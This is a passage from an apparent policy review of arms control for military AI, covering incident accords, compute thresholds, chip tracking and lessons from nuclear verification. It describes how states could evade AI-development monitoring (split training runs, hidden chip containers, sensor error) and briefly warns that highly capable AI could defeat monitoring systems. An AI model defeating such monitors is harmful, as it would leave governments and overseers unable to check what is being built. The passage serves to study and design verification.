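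Their main model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The agreement required ships watching the other navy to keep far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Each side gave advance notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft. The two navies exchanged information about incidents through their attachés and met every year to discuss complaints.

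The accord did not limit the number of ships or require either navy to disclose its secrets. Crews could see violations for themselves, and neither side wanted to lose a ship by accident. In 1985 the American navy secretary, John Lehman, said incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. But the accord could not prevent deliberate confrontations. In February 1988, in the Black Sea, Soviet warships bumped two American ones that had entered waters the Soviet Union claimed.

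Horowitz and Scharre suggest that countries could share information about where they plan to send autonomous systems and consult each other when something goes wrong. A government could also announce that its autonomous ships would fire only if fired upon. If every country did this and the systems worked as promised, none of the ships would fire first. A violation would be visible, although the victim might not know whether the first shot was a malfunction or an order.

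The 1972 rules would need some changes to work for autonomous ships. The Soviet Union had wanted fixed minimum distances between ships, but the United States refused, so the accord relied on captains' judgement. A human captain can judge a safe distance in bad weather or a narrow strait. Programmers would probably need more precise instructions, and a rival who learned the exact limits could provoke an autonomous ship while staying just outside them.

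A collision in March 2023 shows both the promise and the limits of such rules. According to the United States, a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American drone over the Black Sea, forcing the drone's operators to bring it down in the water. Russia denied that the aircraft had touched. Two days later the United States released video from the drone, which gave other governments evidence for judging the dispute. But the 1972 accord, still in force between the two countries, had not prevented the encounter. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that dangerous encounters between the United States and China have also continued, despite accords in 1998 and 2014.

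They also warn that rules fail when breaking them brings a large advantage. Under the law of naval warfare before the First World War, attackers were expected to provide for the safety of a merchant ship's crew. Submarines could not easily do this without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, and they eventually sank ships without warning. Militaries may face the same pressure to break a rule that autonomous weapons must wait for the enemy to shoot first.

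### Marking autonomous systems and keeping them out of some areas

Horowitz and Scharre also suggest marking autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals, so that other forces can tell they are autonomous. A pilot might then be more careful around a machine that could misread a sudden turn. But a mark is only useful if others believe it, and a country might mark a piloted drone as autonomous to keep others away. Many systems can also switch between modes. A misunderstood mark could be more dangerous than no mark, because people would act on it with confidence.

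Countries could also keep autonomous systems out of some places, such as a demilitarised zone or a busy airline route. The most dangerous places are often those that two countries both claim, which makes agreement difficult. A government that withdrew its drones from a disputed island might seem to be giving up part of its claim. The ban would also be hard to verify if other countries could not tell an autonomous drone from a remotely piloted one. A ban on every uncrewed system in the area would be easier to check, but armed forces would lose more by accepting it.

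No governments are publicly known to have agreed on a dedicated incidents accord for autonomous systems, a scheme for marking them, or areas closed to them. Some of the report's other ideas do appear in government commitments. The United States and China have jointly affirmed human control over nuclear use, and the Political Declaration includes testing and training. The overlap with the declaration is unsurprising, since Horowitz joined the Pentagon in 2022 and worked on American policy for autonomous weapons. The US–China incident channel of September 2026 could also take on part of the consulting role, although it is not specifically for encounters between military systems. Governments have so far preferred the ideas that require the least change in what their forces do.

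### What testing standards can do without verification

Common testing standards could reduce accidents even when human control can't be verified. Armed forces already want weapons that work, so a government may follow a good standard even if nobody monitors it. Officials who want more testing can also point to an international commitment when colleagues want to deploy a weapon quickly. Horowitz and Scharre argue that a country that already wants strict human control over nuclear weapons may not need proof that others have it too, since it would keep its own controls anyway.

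Shared doctrine might also prevent militaries from misreading each other's actions. If two navies have explained how their autonomous ships respond to a lost signal, a captain who sees one turn back towards its base is less likely to expect an attack. This works only if the ships usually behave as described. Repeated encounters would provide some evidence of whether they do, even though the software stayed secret.

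The objection to sharing testing methods is that better testing also gives a rival better weapons. Horowitz and Scharre suggest sharing general procedures while keeping technical details secret. The United States already does something similar with legal reviews of new weapons. It encourages other countries to conduct them but does not publish its own. Sharing only general procedures limits the risk, but governments would still have to decide whether they fear a rival's reliable weapons more than its unreliable ones.

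In peacetime, an unreliable weapon that starts a war by accident is probably the greater danger to both sides. Weighing the risks is harder once fighting seems likely. Horowitz and Scharre note that the pressure to cut testing short is greatest just before and during wars, when a government may decide that a poorly tested weapon is better than none.

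## Monitoring chips and data centres to verify limits on AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect that AI will fall in the dead zone and that attempts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". Inspectors would need to see the code, but states will refuse to reveal it because similar algorithms will be used across much of their armed forces and economies.

This prediction about AI is a reasonable extension of the theory, but Vaynman and Volpe's data cannot test it, because they left out technologies that only enable or improve weapons, as they expect AI to do. Electricity was one of the technologies they left out, and a government that feared losing control of an advanced model might want to limit AI much more than any government ever wanted to limit electricity.

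Researchers who think limits are possible mostly accept that inspecting AI software would be very difficult. They instead propose monitoring compute, the computing power developers use to train and run models.

### From inspecting software to counting operations

An older proposal, in Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021), would have inspectors read some of the software inside weapons. It suggested dividing a drone's software into parts that inspectors may examine, such as the part that fires the weapon, and parts that stay secret. If the firing system takes commands only from the inspectable parts, inspectors can trace each command to a person. This would reveal much less than a full inspection. But the owner could change the software after the inspectors left, and Mittelsteadt's methods for detecting changes still needed research.

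Compute monitoring would begin while a company is still training a model. The number of arithmetic operations in a training run is a rough guide to how capable the model may be. An agreement could cover every run that exceeds a certain number of operations, whatever the model is for. Inspectors would not have to distinguish military AI from civilian AI, but the rule would also apply to commercial developers that have nothing to do with weapons.

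Daley describes a demanding version of this idea. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above an agreed size and prohibit undeclared ones. National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that are hard to alter unnoticed. A joint technical office would receive a narrow set of these records and compare them with chip inventories and other evidence. If it found discrepancies, it could ask for access to a site. The governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

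Both countries could still train models of any size, but each would have warning, so it would not have to assume the worst about the other's secret projects.

Daley does not set a threshold. Two of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, would prohibit runs above 10²⁷ operations. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 chips would reach that number in

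10²⁷ / (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 290 days. This speed is roughly 40% of the peak of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, because chips spend part of a training run waiting for data. Nvidia's newer B200 has a little over twice the H100's peak speed, so 100,000 of them would need about 130 days. A developer that could train the model with less precise, 8-bit numbers might finish in about two months. The threshold would be the same, but inspectors would have much less time to discover an undeclared run before it ended.

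### Finding the chips

An inventory of chips could begin at the factory. TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow each new chip from manufacture to a registered data centre. If tracking broke down, governments could halt production. The paper covers only whether this is technically possible, not the commercial and political obstacles.

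Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. If those million chips were as fast as H100s and worked together, they could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about a month. A single site holding them all would use about a gigawatt of electricity, so the owner would probably have to spread them out.

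Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. One researcher's automated classifier recognised every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, but missed all four of the smaller ones. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100s. The table uses these findings and the calculation above to show how many H100s would reach each threshold in 290 days.

| Threshold (operations) | H100s needed | Power | What outsiders could see |
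|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 100,000 | 100 megawatts | A very large site that would be difficult to hide |
| 10²⁶ | 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Distinctive cooling towers, unless the owner conceals them |
| 10²⁵ | 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 10²⁴ | 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Possibly just a 12-metre container |

Electricity records are also of limited use for finding data centres. A data centre that draws 10 megawatts day and night stands out from most offices and shops, but smelters and cryptocurrency mines also use power this way. A data centre that draws 0.1 megawatts would be one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers.

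The 10-megawatt limit for detecting data centres comes from a single piece of public research, and intelligence agencies can probably find smaller ones. But the owners in that sample were not trying to hide their data centres, and a government that was trying could do more to conceal one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends tracking the chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres. If tracking works, inspectors need to search mainly for chips already hidden when the agreement began. Those chips would gradually wear out and fall behind newer ones.

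### Checking what the chips are doing

Finding a data centre shows how much its owner could train there, but not what the owner is training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes six largely independent ways to check, three that use equipment and three that rely on people.

One method is for a company to log what its chips do and for inspectors to repeat some of the work. The inspectors would choose a short stretch of a training run and redo its calculations on a small cluster that both governments trusted. If the results matched, the log would probably be accurate for that stretch. Inspectors could also use power meters and other sensors to estimate the total work the chips had done, which would help show whether the log was complete.

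Small errors in that estimate could conceal large runs. If the sensors were accurate to within 10%, a hypothetical figure, about 10²⁶ operations could go undetected over 290 days at a data centre with 100,000 H100s, and 10²⁷ across ten such centres. As a country's total computing power grew, the same percentage error would conceal larger runs.

Inspectors could also attach devices that copy the data passing between chips and check it against the log. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), suggests limiting how fast chips can exchange data. Large training runs usually require chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does, so a data centre with slow connections between chips could keep serving customers but would struggle to train a large model.

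The most precise evidence could come from the chips. In a method called attestation, a chip could keep a record of its work and sign it with a secret key in its hardware. The signed record could confirm a narrow claim, for example that a run had stayed below the threshold, without revealing the model or its training data. But each government would have to trust the hardware. Chinese officials might suspect that an American chip contained a hidden function for spying, and American officials might suspect that its Chinese owner had tampered with it. Some existing chips may also be too insecure for attestation, so their owners would have to replace them.

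The methods that rely on people are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. They need little new technology, but it is hard to know how well they would work. A secret project with a few loyal employees might have no whistleblower, especially in a country where reporting it could lead to prison.

### How ready the methods are

In 2025 Baker and colleagues concluded that all six methods could eventually provide meaningful evidence, but that until researchers made substantial progress, cheaters could probably get around the ones that use equipment.

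Companies have since started testing some of that equipment. Amodo, a hardware engineering company, describes the work as of mid-2026 in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The company is building a pilot that copies the traffic between chips on a rack of Nvidia H200s and repeats their calculations. Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo has a commercial interest in the field, but tests designed to expose weaknesses are a good sign. The tests are very small compared with a data centre of 100,000 chips.

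Researchers have also tested ways to protect secrets. Lawfare reports that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic showed that organisations could inspect a program together and then run it on private data without revealing the data to each other. This is promising, but the participants wanted the demonstration to succeed, whereas rival governments might try to sabotage the checks or learn more than they should.

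AI could also help parties cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to build monitoring systems that highly capable AI cannot defeat. A human team's failure to break a system today may therefore be weak evidence that the system would still be secure in a few years.

### Why a fixed threshold would weaken

A developer could split a large run among several data centres, companies or countries, so that each part stayed below the threshold. An agreement would need a rule for adding them together, and inspectors would have to recognise that the parts belonged to the same project. Splitting a run used to be impractical because distant chips could not exchange data fast enough. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that newer training methods need to exchange less data, which would also make the draft treaty's limits on data speed less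 effective.

Better algorithms can also let a developer obey the rule and still produce the kind of model it was meant to catch. If the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability halved every year, a level that once took 10²⁷ operations would take 1.25 × 10²⁶ after three years.

Governments could lower the threshold to keep up, but the table shows why this would work only for a while. Each reduction would bring smaller and less conspicuous data centres within the rule. One proposal Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban runs above 10²⁵ operations, and another, the draft treaty, those above 10²⁴. At 10²⁴, a hidden container of chips could break the rule within a year. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips would probably become impossible before the rest of the system failed.

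Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. Further training may take relatively little compute, which is why the draft treaty sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for it. Giving a model more time to reason about each question can bring out new abilities without further training. Even perfect inspections to enforce a limit on training would not detect this.

For these reasons, Daley treats training compute as a useful warning sign for the near future and expects governments to change what they monitor as the technology changes. The agreement would therefore need a way to revise its rules without renegotiating everything. It would also need to detect violations quickly, because inspectors who discovered a prohibited run only after the developer had finished and copied the model would be too late to prevent anything.

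### How better monitoring could make agreement harder

Coe and Vaynman point out that giving weapons inspectors access can reassure one side but endanger the other, and this also applies to data centres. Daley's first warning is that evidence of compliance may be inseparable from valuable secrets. To check the size of a training run, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily the company uses them. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country could assemble computing power in a crisis, or which sites work for its intelligence agencies.

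Daley also warns that AI will improve spying as well as monitoring. Even a series of brief reports that a company is complying could show how often it runs experiments. A rival that combined these reports with satellite pictures, job advertisements and power data might work out when the company's next model was due. The rival could also store the reports and analyse them later with better AI, so a government deciding what to share would have to guess what a rival could learn from it using future systems.

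The third warning is political, because opponents of an agreement can always ask for less uncertainty than governments decide to accept. In the debates over a nuclear test ban, some critics pointed out that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. This was possible, but nobody knew how easily a country could do it without being caught. Opponents emphasised the cases in which cheating would be easiest, while supporters emphasised the practical difficulties. Opponents of an AI agreement could point to split runs or hidden containers in the same way.

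Daley argues that these problems make each other worse. A government that fears spying will share less data, which leaves its rival less certain. The rival's sceptics then demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology could therefore leave fewer agreements both sides would accept.

As a partial remedy, Daley wants inspected governments to be able to check exactly what the monitoring system collects, keeps and passes on. Daley also wants both sides to test possible ways of cheating before negotiations begin, so that negotiators can discuss these using evidence. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley cautions that this does not show that a whole system could withstand a hostile government. Such a system also would not stop intelligence agencies from drawing conclusions from other sources.

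### What nuclear inspectors caught and missed

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), an earlier study that has the same lead author as the RAND paper, examined agreements on the spread of nuclear weapons, on American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failures. However, there were only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and the record would not include undetected violations.

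Weaker inspection systems have failed. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, originally concentrated on sites that governments had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, and this persuaded governments to strengthen them. AI monitoring could easily repeat this mistake, because most proposed methods work best at known data centres and the hardest task is finding hidden ones.

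Baker concludes that preparation could reduce the foreseeable difficulties of AI verification to levels that governments managed with nuclear weapons. Nearly every country has disclosed where its nuclear energy facilities are, and the superpowers told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. Disclosing the location of a data centre is probably no worse. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. But this conclusion depends on whether engineers can develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing what the chips are computing, and that work is unfinished.

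Baker also recommends starting with a limited system that governments can expand. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. International inspectors began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, while the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Inspecting a few declared data centres could be a sensible start for AI. This would reveal little about hidden training runs, but officials would learn what the inspections disclosed and whether both sides could accept it.

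Experts can start working on verification before their governments agree on anything. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the system for detecting nuclear tests. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) recommends doing the technical work on AI now, even if a political agreement seems unlikely. As Daley points out, AI is changing too fast for another 20-year programme, so the experiments would have to be shorter and governments would have to revise the results often.

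### Would limits bind only the honest side?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants AI agreements because it is behind and intends to cheat. They say American courts and agencies would make American companies obey an agreement, but the Communist Party could decide that the rules did not apply in China, so they expect an agreement to slow the United States while China caught up. They want Washington to deny China advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and cloud services, and to develop AI as quickly as possible.

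According to a footnote, Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the article's middle section, which contains most of the argument about verification, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it. The section argues that inspections cannot work because the same model can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. This is a strong objection to inspecting how people use models, but a weaker one to counting the operations in a training run, since inspectors would not need to know what the model was for.

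The section also claims that inspectors cannot check how chips are used, which fits poorly with Dodge and Hochberg's recommendation to deny China computing power. To do that, the United States would have to know who buys chips, where they go and who rents time on them, and a chip inventory needs much of the same information. Their examples of smuggling and of Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud companies do show that today's controls are being evaded. An agreement with inspections might give officials more information than export controls alone, though only about the places China let them visit.

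The most direct reply to the fear of cheating is that rivals verify because they do not trust each other. *If you can't trust then verify* notes that American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, while Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. But those inspectors could watch a single factory gate for an object of a known size, whereas checking AI chips would mean watching many sites for something much less distinctive.

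Dodge and Hochberg make a stronger argument when they discuss Germany after the First World War. Other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to enforce it. Monitoring cannot solve that problem. Daley proposes increasingly severe consequences, from extra inspections to losing access to the other country's market. Governments would still have to impose them, and by then they might have other reasons to avoid a dispute.

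The harm to a country that complies while its rival cheats also depends on the agreement. If the United States obeyed a cap on training and China did not, China could overtake it. Under Daley's version, the United States could keep training larger models and would mainly lose some secrecy about when it did so. Losing that secrecy would still help a cheating rival, but much less.

### Whether the leading country would agree

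Even an honest government might refuse monitoring if it expected to win the AI race. If a small lead could become permanent, advance warning would help only the country that was behind. Daley accepts that the leader would then have no incentive to take part.

The case for an agreement is stronger if leads are temporary. A country that is ahead this year could be surprised by its rival next year, and each might fund emergency projects because it assumes the worst about the other. Panda similarly argues that uncertainty about a rival's nuclear forces encouraged expensive planning for worst cases. Nobody yet knows whether leads in AI are temporary, and the two governments may disagree about it.

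Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that Western control over important parts of the chip supply chain has a half-life of five to ten years. If that control is going to weaken, the United States has a reason to consider talks before China can make enough advanced chips itself, while China has a reason to wait. By negotiating early, the United States might get better terms and a more reliable inventory, since tracking every new chip depends on there being few suppliers.

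Verification could also benefit both sides. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could confirm how foreign customers use its chips, it might be able to replace some broad export bans with narrower rules. American companies would sell more, and Chinese companies could buy chips for uses that both governments accept. But the American government would have to trust the checks, and it would probably not rely on equipment that engineers have tested only on a few racks.

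According to Amodo, prominent figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing the development of advanced AI. Their request does not commit their companies to slowing down, and it is even weaker evidence of what the US or Chinese government would accept.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Most of these proposals borrow from nuclear arms control, and experts disagree about whether that is wise. In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, McNamara (2024) reports that some find the comparison helpful for understanding competition in AI, while others consider it irrelevant and a distraction from rules suited to AI's own features.

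The comparison can also confuse two kinds of inspection. Panda distinguishes the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks on civilian nuclear programmes from the checks that rivals such as the United States and Russia make on each other's weapons. Daley's proposal combines the two, since a joint office would examine company records to reassure two competing governments. Experience with either kind alone may not show that the combination would work.

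Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, defend the nuclear comparison because it offers the longest record of hostile superpowers building systems to check on each other. But they note that nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements. To tell banned SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25s, for example, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads. No similar measurement shows whether an AI model will be dangerous. Counting chips and operations gives inspectors something physical to measure, but the counts are only a rough substitute for the danger that governments care about.

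Vermeer's RAND study compares AI with several earlier technologies. The lessons for AI depend partly on whether it takes large resources to develop and how much of it is physical. Nuclear inspections are a reasonable model as long as a dangerous training run needs 100,000 chips. If a container of chips became enough for such a run, the old American controls on encryption software would be a better guide, and determined users got around those controls.
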